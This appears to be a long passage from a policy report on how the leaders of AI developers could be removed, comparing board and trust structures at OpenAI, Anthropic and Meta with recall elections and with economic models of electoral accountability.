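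If Mowshowitz is right, the trust would face the same problem as OpenAI's board in 2023, when OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated by threatening to leave, although they had no vote. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, and could also vote with the founders to override the trustees. A failsafe is reasonable, since five trustees with no financial stake could make a terrible decision. But this one gives the deciding votes to the people most likely to side with the chief executive, whether or not he deserves to stay.

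The trustees' expertise matters too. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. The directors it had elected by October included Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. They know how to run large organisations, but they would probably need outside advice to tell whether an agent had escaped because of bad management or an unforeseeable flaw. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

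### When one founder holds the votes

At Meta, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg also decides who sits on the board. He holds about 60% of the votes through shares with extra voting power, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove most of the directors | The OpenAI Foundation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Zuckerberg |
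| Who chooses the people with that power | The foundation's own directors | The existing trustees | Nobody, because the power comes with his shares |
| How others can get round them | Two-thirds of shareholders' votes can remove directors, within a yearly limit | The founders and employees can overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading | They can't while he keeps a majority |

Meta's directors could still vote to dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then replace them and get his job back. Musk has a similar hold over SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts Musk's concentrated power with the arrangement at Anthropic, where the seven founders must reach a majority among themselves. Amodei needs at least three of the others to agree with him, and even together the founders can't choose most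 of the board.

A founder's control of a company has some advantages for safety. Zuckerberg could delay a dangerous model for a year and investors could not dismiss him, whereas a chief executive without that protection might lose the job. But he is equally protected when he is wrong. Shareholder activists raised child-safety policies at Meta's annual meetings for years, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, and Zuckerberg still had enough votes to keep his job.

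## Recall votes and time-limited mandates

Meta's shareholders can't outvote Zuckerberg, and the public has no vote on who runs any AI company. In some places, however, voters can hold a recall, a vote on whether to remove an elected politician before the term ends. Nineteen US states allow recalls of state officials. Peru has used recalls more than any other country, and over 5,000 of its local officials faced one between 1997 and 2013.

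### From petition to successor

A recall usually starts with a petition. The organisers must collect signatures from a set share of voters, often by a deadline, and election officials check them. If enough are valid, the officials call a vote. If the office-holder loses, they must be replaced.

Many laws also protect office-holders from recall for part of their term, which gives them time to produce results that voters can judge. Taiwan's legislators, for example, can't face a recall in their first year. *Testing Selectorate Theory* (Camacho, 2018) describes the Peruvian rules below, which applied until a later reform.

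| | Reason required | Signatures needed | Protected period | What removes the office-holder | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (MPs) | A prison sentence, a conviction for false expenses claims, or a long suspension | 10% of the constituency's voters within six weeks | None at the start of a term | The petition itself | Winner of a by-election, in which the recalled MP may stand |
| California (governor) | None | 12% of the votes cast at the last election for governor, within 160 days | None at the start of a term | A majority of votes | Chosen on the same ballot |
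| Taiwan (legislators) | None | 10% of the constituency's voters, after a smaller first petition | First year | More votes for removal than against, with those in favour making up at least a quarter of eligible voters | Winner of a by-election |
| Peru (mayors) | Stated, but with no need for proof | 25% of voters, up to 400,000 | First and last years, and no second vote in the same term | A majority of valid votes, with turnout of at least 50% | The next councillor on the mayor's list, or a new election if more than a third of the council also falls |

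Small changes to these thresholds can decide which officials stay in office. In 1997 Peru's electoral court required a majority of the votes cast, and voters removed 42 of the 61 mayors who faced a recall. In 2001 the court required a majority of all registered voters, and only 12 of 166 mayors lost their jobs. From 2005 it counted only valid votes, and that year voters removed 11 of 19. Camacho attributes the swings to the rule, but it can't be the only cause, because the removal rate gradually fell to 27% by 2012 with no further change in how the court counted a majority. Still, better mayors are unlikely to explain the drop from 69% in 1997 to 7% in 2001.

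A high threshold can make a recall power useless. Colombians began 161 recall attempts up to 2015. Of these, 41 reached a vote, and all 41 failed because turnout was too low. A minimum turnout also gives the office-holder's supporters a reason to stay at home. In British Columbia, a recall petition needs signatures from more than 40% of voters. Campaigners had launched 26 petitions by 2020 without formally removing anyone, although one legislator resigned while officials were checking the signatures.

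### Britain requires misconduct first

Under Britain's Recall of MPs Act 2015, the Speaker of the House of Commons opens a recall petition only after one of the three events in the table, and voters can't start one. A suspension counts if it lasts at least 10 sitting days or 14 calendar days and follows a report from the committee that polices MPs' conduct.

By the 2024 general election, petitions had opened against six MPs. Four lost their seats, one survived because only 9.4% of voters signed, and one resigned before his petition closed. Several others, including the former prime minister Boris Johnson, resigned before a petition could open, so the Act has probably removed more MPs than this count includes. But voters cannot use it to remove an MP who is honest but ineffective. A parliamentary committee warned in 2012 that a broader recall might deter MPs from decisions that were unpopular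 locally but served the country in the long term.

When recall depends on a finding of misconduct, whoever makes that finding has a lot of power. The standards commissioner found that Owen Paterson, an MP, had broken lobbying rules, but in November 2021 the government told its MPs to vote against his 30-day suspension, and the Commons rejected it. The suspension would have triggered a recall petition. The government backed down after an outcry, and Paterson resigned. Rob Roberts, another MP, served a six-week suspension for sexual misconduct but never faced a petition, because the panel that judged him was not a committee of the House. Parliament closed that loophole but did not apply the change to Roberts.

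Some US states also require misconduct as grounds for a recall. In Washington State, a judge decides whether the charges would justify one if they were true, and voters then decide whether to believe them.

### California in 2003

California requires no reason to recall an official. Opponents of its governor, Gray Davis, announced a petition in February 2003, about a month into his second term. They needed 897,156 signatures. This target was unusually low because the state bases it on the votes cast at the previous election, and turnout in 2002 had been the lowest in modern times. The campaign was still short of money until Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman who hoped to become governor, contributed $1.7 million to pay for advertising and signature collectors. Officials eventually certified about 1.36 million signatures.

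Voters decided on 7 October whether to remove Davis and, separately, who should replace him. Removal won with 55.4% of the vote, and Arnold Schwarzenegger beat 134 other candidates for the job with 48.6%. He received 4.2 million votes, slightly more than the 4.0 million cast to keep Davis, but the rules did not require this. Davis needed half the votes to stay, while a replacement needed only to finish first, so someone much less popular than the governor could have replaced him.

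Davis's opponents blamed him for the state's finances and for its electricity crisis, which had brought blackouts and much higher bills. The recall was about his performance, and nobody had to prove a crime. But deregulation under his predecessor and market manipulation by energy companies had also contributed to the crisis, and the ballot gave voters no way to separate out his share of the blame.

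### Taiwan in 2025

In 2025, Taiwanese civic groups tried to recall most of the district legislators of the Kuomintang (KMT), the largest party in parliament. They objected to the party's budget cuts and to laws that expanded parliament's powers and obstructed the constitutional court. The president's party, the DPP, supported the groups. Campaigners submitted the first proposals on 3 February, the earliest day the law allowed.

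Thirty-one KMT legislators faced a vote, 24 of them on 26 July and seven on 23 August, and all kept their seats. In every case more people voted against removal than for it. The KMT's petitions against DPP legislators never reached a vote. The only politician with more votes for removal than against was a DPP county councillor, who kept her seat because fewer than a quarter of eligible voters had voted to remove her.

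With so many targets from one party, the campaign looked more like a second general election than a judgement on 31 individuals. Voters seem to have treated it that way, and the legislators' own records probably mattered little. Taiwan's experience suggests that making recall easy does not necessarily lead to many removals, though the campaign still occupied the country's politics for half a year.

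### Who starts recalls in Peru, and who loses them

Peru provides most of the systematic evidence on recalls because it has held so many. Holland and Incio (2019), in *Imperfect Recall*, argue that people organise them to pursue political vendettas. Recalls began more often against mayors who had won narrowly and against women mayors. Haman (2021), in *Recall Elections*, also links recalls to narrow victories.

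Artiles, Kleine-Rueschkamp and León-Ciliotta report in *Accountability, Political Capture, and Selection into Politics* that 22% of those who promoted recalls in 2012 had lost the previous election. The true share is probably higher, because a politician can ask someone else to file the papers. The paper also cites Holland and Incio's finding that over half of all petitions were filed as soon as the law allowed, when the mayor had little record to judge. Nobody could verify the most common complaints, such as incompetence or broken promises.

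But Holland and Incio find that a mayor's performance does matter once a recall has been organised and citizens vote. Porras-Mendoza, Hankla and Martinez-Vazquez (2021), in *Electoral Accountability and Fiscal Federalism*, reach a similar conclusion with more direct measures of local services. They compared 1,632 municipalities between 2011 and 2014. The mayor faced no recall in 1,267 of them, survived one in 276, and was removed by voters in 89.

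Mayors had about 28% lower odds of a worse outcome, meaning a recall vote or removal, where rubbish was collected daily. Each extra percentage point in the primary school dropout rate was associated with about 4% higher odds. Spending on construction and other investment seemed to lower the odds, while spending on wages and running costs seemed to raise them. After allowing for these differences, female mayors had roughly 1.8 times the odds of male mayors.

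These are correlations, and some are weaker than they look. The rubbish-collection figures date from 2010, but the mayors took office in January 2011, so voters may have been rewarding them for services they inherited. The apparent benefit of higher total spending disappears in one of the two models that test it. All the factors together explain only a small part of which mayors got into trouble. Still, the study is some evidence that voters respond to uncollected rubbish, as one would expect.

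### Who stands for office after a recall

Artiles and colleagues study how removing a mayor by recall affects the next election. They compare municipalities where the mayor narrowly lost a recall vote with ones where the mayor narrowly survived. Such close results are nearly random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike, and differences in who stands at the next election probably result from the recall.

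Where the mayor had lost the recall vote, candidates in the next election were less qualified. They were 8.5 percentage points less likely to have attended university, compared with an average of 39%, and 11 points less likely to have worked in the public sector. They also had about half a year less education, though that estimate is less certain. In places where over three-quarters of people spoke an indigenous language, fewer candidates were indigenous.

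The researchers think this happens because potential candidates learn from a successful recall that they could lose the job however well they do it, so people with good careers elsewhere decide not to run. Other results support this explanation. Most of the effect came from municipalities where a losing candidate had started the recall, and it did not depend on how much of the budget the removed mayor had spent, a common measure of performance in Peru. The effect also appeared in neighbouring municipalities that had held no recall, so a change of mayor can't be the whole explanation.

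Voters offset much of the damage by choosing the better candidates. The mayors they elected had only slightly less education than those elsewhere, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But spending in these municipalities then fell by about a third, and revenue fell by even more. The reasons are unclear from the study.

The comparable danger for an AI developer is that capable people would refuse to lead it if a rival could have them removed whatever they did. Every municipality in the study had a recall law, so the study does not show that having one deters good candidates. It suggests that they are deterred when they see the law used for reasons unrelated to performance. Artiles and colleagues recommend requiring plausible evidence of mismanagement or poor performance before a vote goes ahead. That would still allow recall for poor performance but make this ground harder to abuse.

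### Why the studies disagree

Separating the stages of a recall resolves some of the disagreement. Politicians who lost the election have strong reasons to start a recall, while ordinary voters gain nothing personally from one and have more reason to care about services such as rubbish collection. Camacho finds that mayors respond to each group differently. He compared changes in spending across 1,459 municipalities during the 2012 recalls. While organisers were still collecting signatures, threatened mayors spent more on staff, supplies and debt repayment, which could include jobs and contracts for people who might otherwise support the petition. Once a vote was certain, they spent more on basic infrastructure and services such as education and health.

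Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. In *Incentive Effect of Legislative Recall Elections*, Zhu (2023) criticises studies that treat frequent recalls as a sign of accountability. Frequent recalls might mean that voters are keeping politicians in line, or that elections are failing and losers are taking revenge. If politicians feared recall enough to behave well, recalls would rarely take place.

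Japanese voters can dissolve a local assembly by majority vote if a third of the electorate signs a petition, according to International IDEA's *Legal provisions for recall at national level*. Between 1947 and 2014, campaigners began 1,527 signature collections against local politicians and assemblies, and 485 binding votes followed. Most of the activity came just after the Second World War and during major reorganisations of local government, and it has almost stopped since. Zhu counts Okamoto and Serdült's 2020 study of these recalls as evidence of limited accountability. The decline could mean that the threat of recall works or that people have forgotten about it, and the number of recalls can't show which.

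The studies measure different outcomes. A recall could punish bad mayors and still discourage good candidates, so Porras-Mendoza et al. and Artiles et al. could both be right.

### Choosing the successor before the vote

How a successor is chosen affects who wants a recall. Under Peru's old rules, opposition parties tried to remove a third of the council along with the mayor, because that forced a new election. Rivals within the mayor's own party preferred to remove only the mayor, so that one of them would move up. A reform that Porras-Mendoza and colleagues date to 2015 let a removed mayor nominate the successor, which took away much of the rivals' incentive. Only 29 municipalities held a recall during the 2014–2018 term, whereas 260 mayors had faced one in 2012 alone.

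Artiles and colleagues credit the successor rule for the drop in recalls. But Peru also limited recalls to a single round in the third year and banned mayors from immediate re-election, and either change could have contributed to the drop. The successor rule may also make removal less effective, because little may change if a failing leader can hand the job to a loyal deputy.

A constructive vote of no confidence takes the opposite approach, because it removes a leader only by naming a successor. The German parliament can dismiss the chancellor only this way, with a majority of all its members, and has tried twice. In 1972 Willy Brandt's opponents fell two votes short, and in 1982 Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt. Bolivia used a local version, in which a town council could remove its mayor with a three-fifths majority.

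Requiring agreement on a successor before a leader is removed prevents a gap in leadership, and it stops people who agree on nothing else from combining to bring a leader down. Such a rule would have helped OpenAI's directors when they dismissed Altman, because they might have found a permanent replacement the staff would accept, or learned that nobody suitable would take the job. However, a bad leader can survive under this rule because the opposition is divided, and it is hard to recruit a new chief executive without the current one hearing about it. A company could reduce both problems by keeping an approved interim leader ready, ideally someone with no chance of getting the job permanently, since a deputy who stood to gain would have the same motive as the Peruvian councillors.

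### Who could recall an AI developer's leaders?

No AI developer is subject to public recall. Directors, shareholders, a foundation or a trust can remove the leaders of the main companies, and none of them has to consult the public. A recall might not need new legislation. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust already control the companies' boards through special shares, and another body could hold such a share and be required to follow the result of a recall vote.

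Deciding who should vote is harder. A town has a register of voters, but an AI developer affects people in almost every country, including many who never use its products. There are at least five possible electorates. One is a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot who hear evidence before they decide.

| Electorate | Knowledge | Independence | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
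| Shareholders | Good on finances, limited on safety | Weak, because they profit from growth, and founders may hold most of the votes | They own the company, but most people at risk own no shares |
| Staff | The best view of how leaders made decisions | Weak, because their pay and shares depend on the company | Narrow, as a few thousand people would decide for everyone else |
| Users | Good on the product, poor on what happens inside the company | Mixed, because they don't work for the company but may rely on it | Broad, but leaves out non-users |
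| Citizens' assembly | Little at first, but members can question experts | Strong, if the developer has no say over members or witnesses | A fair sample of the public, though nobody elected it |
| Coalition of states | Good, if their agencies can test the models | Independent of the company, but not of national rivalries | Depends on how democratic the governments are and which countries are left out |

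Staff know the most, but as the fight over Altman showed, they may have money at stake in who leads the company. A vote of users would be the easiest to manipulate, because the developer would hold the list of voters and could address all of them through its own product. Someone would also have to verify that each account belonged to one real person. Governments have expertise and authority, but the Fable dispute shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell a safety decision from a political one.

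A citizens' assembly looks like the best choice for the final decision, mainly because members chosen by lot for a single case would have nothing to gain. Peru's recalls went wrong because the people who started them wanted the mayor's job. AI companies have similar rivals, including Musk, and a petition open to anyone would give those rivals another way to attack, as Issa did with his money in California.

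The assembly's members would need help with the evidence, and they should not have to decide when to meet. In most German states that allow voters to recall a mayor, only the town council can start the process, usually with a two-thirds majority, and the public then votes. An AI recall could work similarly. After a confirmed serious incident, independent evaluators or a board's safety committee would open a case, publish the facts, and let the assembly decide whether the leaders should stay. The company would still control much of the evidence, and a skilled chief executive might charm 100 strangers more easily than a board they have worked with for years. But unlike voters in California, the assembly would have to hear both sides and give reasons for its decision.

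Any such process would be slow. Davis's opponents received permission to collect signatures in March 2003, and the vote took place 28 weeks later. The Hugging Face affair was over in less than half that time. A recall could have decided afterwards whether OpenAI's leaders should keep their jobs, but someone else would have needed the authority to stop the tests.

### Mandates that expire

Leaders with a time-limited mandate must win support for a new one when it runs out, so their critics can wait for that point instead of collecting enough votes to remove them. The yearly terms of Anthropic's trustees don't have this effect, because nobody outside the trust decides whether to renew them.

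Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, proposes that countries running a joint AI project govern it under an explicitly temporary arrangement. The founding countries would accept rules for a limited period and then negotiate new ones, instead of trying to write a permanent constitution for a technology they don't yet understand. This could also make the project easier to start, since a country might accept a small share of the votes for a few years that it would never accept permanently.

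Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, is a precedent that Forethought has studied as a model for governing AI. Its members signed interim agreements in 1964 and aimed to replace them by 1970. The United States began with a majority of the votes and gave it up in the permanent agreement, so the planned renegotiation shifted power towards the other members. But the interim rules applied until the permanent agreement took effect in 1973, three years late.

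A delay like that could matter much more in AI, where three years can separate very different generations of models. If the old rules continue until everyone agrees on new ones, the countries that benefit from them have an incentive to stall. If all authority ends on the expiry date, nobody may be legally in charge of systems that are still running. The founding agreement could avoid both problems by allowing the project to maintain and secure its existing models after the deadline, but not to train more powerful ones until its members agree on new terms. Even a strict expiry date is a scheduled review, so the members would still need a way to replace the project's leaders before that date.

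## How the threat of removal changes behaviour

A power to remove leaders before a fixed date can change how they behave even if nobody uses it. Economists and political scientists have worked out the theory mostly for elections, but it applies wherever one person acts for another who can reward or punish them. The chapter *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon 2012, first published in 1999) lists chief executives and their boards as an example alongside politicians and voters.

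The theory describes two ways removal can help. Sanctioning uses the threat of removal to make the present leader try harder. Selection uses past results to keep able leaders and replace weak ones. Both work without proof that a leader broke a rule, but they depend on other conditions and can interfere with each other.

### When effort pays

Suppose overseers keep a leader whose results pass a test and dismiss one whose results don't. The leader can improve the chance of passing by making an effort, such as spending months on safeguards that users will never notice. Call the chance of passing q1 with the effort and q0 without it. Let R be the value to the leader of staying in the job rather than leaving, and let e be the value to the leader of avoiding the effort.

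A leader who makes the effort can expect q1 × R − e. One who doesn't can expect q0 × R. The effort is therefore worth making when

(q1 − q0) × R ≥ e

Suppose keeping the job is worth R = 10 to a leader and the burden of effort is e = 2. If effort raises the chance of passing from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader expects 7 with effort and 6 without it, so the leader makes the effort. Now suppose the chance of passing is still 0.9 with effort but 0.8 without it. The leader then expects 7 with effort and 8 without it, and coasts because the test is too easy to pass without trying.

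*The Control of Politicians* (Barro, 1973) contains an early version of this condition. In its model, a politician profits from overspending, for example because overpaid contractors return some of the money as campaign contributions. Voters set a spending limit and re-elect only a politician who keeps to it. They can see the spending, so a politician who complies is certain to pass and one who doesn't is certain to fail (q1 = 1 and q0 = 0). The politician complies if the income given up this term is less than the loss from leaving office next term, discounted because it comes later.

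Even these well-informed voters can't get everything they want, because if they set the limit too low, the politician will take as much as possible in one term and accept defeat. The threat also doesn't work in a politician's last term. For that term, Barro suggests a pension that depends on good conduct, or a political party that rewards good conduct with a later appointment.

Ferejohn (1986) points out in *Incumbent performance and electoral control* that the last-term problem can spread backwards. Voters who expect a bad final term won't re-elect anyone to serve it. The term before it then becomes the last one, and the same reasoning applies to that term. His model avoids the problem by having no known final term.

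### Setting the pass mark

In Ferejohn's model, voters see only results, which depend on both the politician's effort and luck. The politician first learns how favourable conditions are and then decides how hard to work. The result is the effort multiplied by the conditions, so in bad times it takes a lot of work to meet the voters' standard for re-election, and the politician may give up.

For example, suppose conditions are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each unit of effort lowers the leader's utility by 1, and keeping the job raises it by 1. The leader then makes either just enough effort to pass or none.

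| Pass mark | When the leader tries | How often the leader passes | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Conditions of 0.2 or better | 80% of the time | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | Conditions of 0.5 or better | 50% of the time | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | Conditions of 0.8 or better | 20% of the time | 0.16 |

A low mark requires too little of the leader, and a high one makes the leader give up too often. At the best mark, 0.5, the leader loses the job half the time. Because all the leaders in this model are equally able, frequent dismissals don't mean those dismissed were unusually bad.

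Overseers can demand more of a leader when the job is worth more, and less when a dismissed leader has a good chance of coming back, which Ferejohn thinks is a weakness of two-party systems. A chief executive who expects staff and investors to force a return, as OpenAI's did for Altman, has little to fear from a board. In Ferejohn's model, challengers matter only because they are available to replace the leader. Overseers ignore their promises, since any challenger would face the same temptations once in office.

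The voters also have to agree on how to judge the politician. If each voter cares only about their own share of the benefits, a politician can satisfy the majority that demands the least and ignore everyone else. Voters then lower their demands to join that majority, until they demand nothing. They can regain control by judging the politician on one overall measure, such as the state of the economy. AI companies have a similar problem when their investors, staff and safety committees want different things, because a leader who disappoints one group can turn to another for support.

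Gieczewski and Li (2023) show that voters do better by starting with a demanding pass mark and relaxing it over time. Their comment, which shares the title *Incumbent performance and electoral control* with Ferejohn's paper, corrects his view that the best pass mark stays the same. The prospect of an easier pass mark later makes the job more valuable now, so the politician works harder to keep it. Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos also find that the best incentives change over a career. Under these incentives, first-term politicians are among the hardest-working and the most likely to lose office, and good results make a politician's position more secure.

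This advice is awkward for AI because, if models become more dangerous as they become more capable, a developer's board would be relaxing its demands just as mistakes became more harmful. The board could instead offer higher pay to a leader with a good record, which would also make the job more valuable without lowering the safety standard.

### Replacing weak leaders

In Ferejohn's model, all leaders are alike, so dismissing one serves only to motivate the next. Selection matters when leaders differ in quality and overseers can't tell in advance which are better.

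Suppose leaders are tested halfway through their terms, and that 70 of every 100 are able and 30 are weak. Able leaders fail 10% of the time and weak ones 40% of the time, so 7 able leaders and 12 weak ones fail. A leader who fails therefore has a 7 in 19 chance of being able, or about 37%. A leader who passes has about a 78% chance of being able.

Dismissing a leader who fails and choosing another from the same pool raises the chance of having an able one by 0.33, to 0.70. Overseers have to weigh this gain against the drawbacks of the change. If new leaders fail later tests at the same rates, the risk of another failure falls from about 29% to 19%, which might easily justify a few months of disruption.

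If only 40% of the available replacements are able, the gain is just 0.03, and the risk of another failure falls by about one percentage point. Almost any drawback of changing leaders would outweigh that. Dismissal is no longer worthwhile, even though the leader's record has not improved, because a replacement would on average be barely better.

### Why overseers may not carry out the threat

Fearon argues that voters who want the best available leader can't also commit themselves to punishing every bad result. After a failure, voters can't change how hard the leader tried, so they care about who would do better next, and that may be the leader who has just failed. A leader who expects this has less reason to try.

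The same test shows how this can happen. Suppose a chief executive has such a good record that the board is 95% sure she is able. If she fails once, the figure drops to 83%, still well above the 70% the board could expect from a replacement. The board will probably keep her, and she knows it. Now suppose the board is only 40% sure of another chief executive. Passing the test raises the figure to 50%, which isn't enough to save his job. Neither gains anything by trying harder on this test. The threat of removal works best on leaders whom the board rates close to a likely replacement.

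Ferejohn avoids this problem because the leaders in his model are identical. Voters lose nothing by replacing one with another, so they are willing to carry out the threat, but they would also lose nothing by keeping the current one. Maskin and Tirole observe in *The Politician and the Judge* that discipline in such models depends on voters settling this tie in a particular way. Even a small known difference in ability could break the tie and leave the threat empty.

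Other researchers think Fearon's conflict is less general than it looks. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose note in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* that in many models, selection itself creates an incentive, because politicians will work hard to seem competent if voters keep only those who do. In their own model, incompetent politicians never achieve good results, and competent ones are certain to achieve them only if they make an effort. Voters who simply want competence therefore re-elect a politician only after a good result, which gives competent politicians a reason to try.

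The conflict also disappears if leaders differ in how much they need a threat to make them work hard. In *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability*, Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2019) assume that good governors always work hard, while bad ones do so only if they might win another term. Poor results are then a sign of a bad governor, so voters have reason to dismiss anyone who produces them. But when bad governors work hard to win re-election, voters find it harder to tell them from good ones. The researchers estimate that this weakens selection among American governors by about 30%.

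The newest work in this line, *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025), allows for both effects over a long period. In its model, voters face some politicians who always make an effort and others who may shirk, and good long-run results are always possible. Where conditions favour incentives, the threat of replacement can sustain effort, though some shirking may persist. In other conditions, the threat never fully disciplines the shirkers, and selection matters more.

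So Fearon's argument doesn't show that overseers must choose between the two. It applies most strongly when ability and effort are separate, and a gifted leader can keep the job with little effort. That is a realistic worry at an AI company whose chief executive is brilliant at building products but careless about safety. A board could partly limit its own discretion by adopting a rule in advance, as American banking law does when it requires executives of a badly undercapitalised bank to show why they should stay. However, such a rule will sometimes remove a leader the board would rather have kept.

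### Choosing what is popular

A leader can also respond to the threat by making worse decisions. The political economist Kenneth Shotts and his co-authors define pandering as choosing a policy that voters think is best while knowing that another would serve them better. Snyder (2011) describes their example of Earl Warren, the governor of California in 1950. Warren had denounced a plan to make University of California staff swear loyalty oaths. Seven months later, while facing a difficult election, he proposed an oath for all state employees. According to Shotts, Warren's later writings show that he knew the oath was likely to be ineffective and violated the spirit of the First Amendment.

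Maskin and Tirole show when this happens. In their model, an official makes one decision before an election and another after it, and knows each time which option is best for the public. The public knows only which option seems more likely to be right. Most officials share the public's aims, but some want the opposite. Maskin and Tirole first assume that voters won't learn before the election whether the first decision was right.

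Suppose the popular option is right 60% of the time and 80% of officials share the public's aims. An official values making her preferred choice at 4 and being in office next term at 6, with next term's benefits discounted by 10%. If she prefers the unpopular option and chooses it, she gains 4 now and loses office. If she panders by choosing the popular option, she gives up the 4 now but expects 0.9 × (4 + 6) = 9 next term. Every official in her position therefore panders.

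The first decision is then right 60% of the time. The second is right 80% of the time, because officials face no further election and do as they like. On average, they make 1.4 correct decisions out of two, compared with 1.6 for officials whom nobody could remove. The election also doesn't help voters find better officials, because all officials make the same choice before it.

If being in office were worth nothing in itself, pandering would bring only 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and officials would follow their own judgement. Voters could then learn something from an unpopular choice, because officials who don't share their aims make such choices more often. Replacing the officials who made one would raise the average to about 1.63. In this example, the threat of removal does a lot of harm when leaders badly want to stay and slightly improves matters when they don't. Ferejohn concluded instead that a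 more valuable job gives voters more control, because the voters in his model see results, while the voters here see only the decision.

Better information can therefore solve the problem. Maskin and Tirole find that even officials who badly want to stay in office will choose correctly if voters are likely enough to learn in time whether the decision was right. But partial information can mislead. In a later model by Shotts and Scott Ashworth, which Snyder also describes, voters keep a leader who made a popular choice unless someone proves it wrong, but keep one who made an unpopular choice only if someone proves it right. News media that sometimes make mistakes can increase pandering, because a leader may fear unfair criticism of a sound but unpopular decision. Media that criticise only clear errors can sometimes reduce pandering.

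A chief executive who wants to delay a new model faces the same unequal burden of proof. Investors will be satisfied if she releases it and nothing goes wrong, even if she was merely lucky, but she can't show them an accident that a delay prevented. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra may have been right, but outsiders can't observe what would have happened if it had been released earlier. An auditor who confirmed the evidence for a delay at the time would help, provided the auditor was accurate and investors believed the findings.

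Which decisions are popular depends on who can remove the leader. Investors may want an early launch, while a foundation concerned with safety may prefer a delay. A leader who answers to the foundation could pander to it by announcing a pause that achieves nothing, or by holding back a useful model that she knows is safe.

Maskin and Tirole also find that officials who can lose their jobs have less reason to gather information. Learning that the unpopular option is right is of little use to an official who won't risk losing their job by choosing it. Similarly, a chief executive who would lose her job for cancelling a launch has little reason to pay for a test that might show she should cancel it.

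They conclude that highly technical decisions are best left to people who don't face re-election. This is an argument for an AI developer to let a protected safety committee decide whether a model is ready, while keeping the chief executive removable for how the company performs. They also suggest that officials whom nobody can remove should have less discretion, because their decisions don't help the public replace bad officials. The short, published list of stops that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would limit discretion in this way.

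### Working to the measure

Some leaders respond to a test by improving the figures instead of what they are meant to measure. Suppose a board will dismiss its chief executive if the company reports too many serious incidents, and keeping her job is worth R = 10 to her. Preventing incidents takes effort equivalent to 2 and raises her chance of passing from 0.6 to 0.9, for a net gain of 1. If she can raise it just as much by classifying incidents as minor, with effort equivalent to 1, she gains 2. The threat gives her a reason to act, but she gains more from the action that leaves the public no safer.

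The threat of dismissal also gives her no reason to work on anything the test leaves out. If the board counts only cyberattacks, she has no incentive to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. For that task q1 and q0 are equal, so no value of R is large enough to make the effort worthwhile. She may still do the work because she cares about it, but the threat will lead her to spend more of her time on preventing cyberattacks.

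In Ferejohn's model, voters judge a politician by their own well-being, which the politician can't easily falsify. Overseers who rely on an AI developer's own figures need outsiders to check those figures, as bank regulators do. Even accurate figures can distort a leader's priorities if they cover only some of the dangers.

### What each model needs

In both models, a leader may lose the job despite doing nothing wrong, as 7 of the 19 who failed in the selection example would. But if any of the conditions below is missing, allowing removal for poor performance may achieve little.

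| | Sanctioning | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Can be identical, but must want to keep the job | Must differ in ways that last into the next period |
| The test | Effort must improve the chance of passing by at least e/R | Able leaders must pass more often than weak ones |
| Overseers | Must be willing to remove a leader who fails | Must be able to compare the leader with likely replacements |
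| Replacements | Must be available, though not necessarily better | Must be better than the failing leader by enough to justify the cost of change |
| The future | The leader must care about what happens after the test | The new leader must stay long enough for the improvement to matter |

For sanctioning, overseers need only a test that leaders are more likely to pass if they make an effort. They don't have to establish whether a particular leader did so, but they will punish some leaders for bad luck.

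### When the replacement is a rival

If a regulator takes an AI developer's model off the market, many of its customers will move to rivals. The regulator should therefore ask whether those rivals are any safer. The best safety framework that Stelling and colleagues scored was well ahead of the typical one, at least on paper, so driving customers away from the developer behind it could easily make things worse.

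An accident at one developer can also be evidence of problems at others, as Anthropic's search of its old test transcripts showed. In the selection example, a leader's failure didn't change the quality of the pool. But if all the leading developers train and test their models in similar ways, a failure at one should also lower an overseer's opinion of its rivals, which reduces the gain from switching.

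The same rivals weaken the threat against individual leaders by offering them jobs, as Microsoft did for Altman when OpenAI's board dismissed him. If staying is worth 10 to a chief executive and a job at a rival would be worth 5, then R is only 5. An effort that costs 2 and raises the chance of passing from 0.6 to 0.9 is no longer worthwhile, because the expected gain is only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Making leaders forfeit pay after a serious safety failure would restore some of the difference between staying and being removed, even if a competitor offered them a job.

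Ferejohn also assumes that the candidates don't collude, which he considers plausible when there are many of them. But only a few companies build the most capable AI models. They could weaken the threat of removal even without a secret agreement, since each could point to the others' low standards as a reason not to raise its own.

Barro's last-term problem could be even more serious here. A developer's leaders may believe that the next model will put them permanently ahead, or that an accident with it would leave nobody in a position to punish them. Either belief makes the coming months feel like a last term, so the prospect of dismissal at a later review will hardly affect what they do. Overseers would then have to rely on powers they can use beforehand, such as stopping a training run.

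Where a later review still matters to a developer, common minimum standards would make the threat of removal more credible. A regulator would be more willing to withdraw one company's model if it had good reason to expect customers to move to something safer. The standards would have to cover rival models before the first company failed, because making those models safer afterwards could take longer than the regulator would be willing to leave customers without one.

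## Whether voters judge performance well when there is no scandal

In theory, the power to remove leaders can make them work harder and help overseers replace weak ones. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from elections, because thousands of politicians have faced voters and public records show how their towns, states and countries fared. The useful cases for judging a performance ground for removal are ordinary elections, where nobody accuses the politician of a crime and voters have to decide whether the results were good enough.

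### Governors who can and can't run again

Many American states limit how many terms a governor can serve. A governor in a final term cannot run again, so if the threat of losing an election improves performance, these governors should do worse than those who can.

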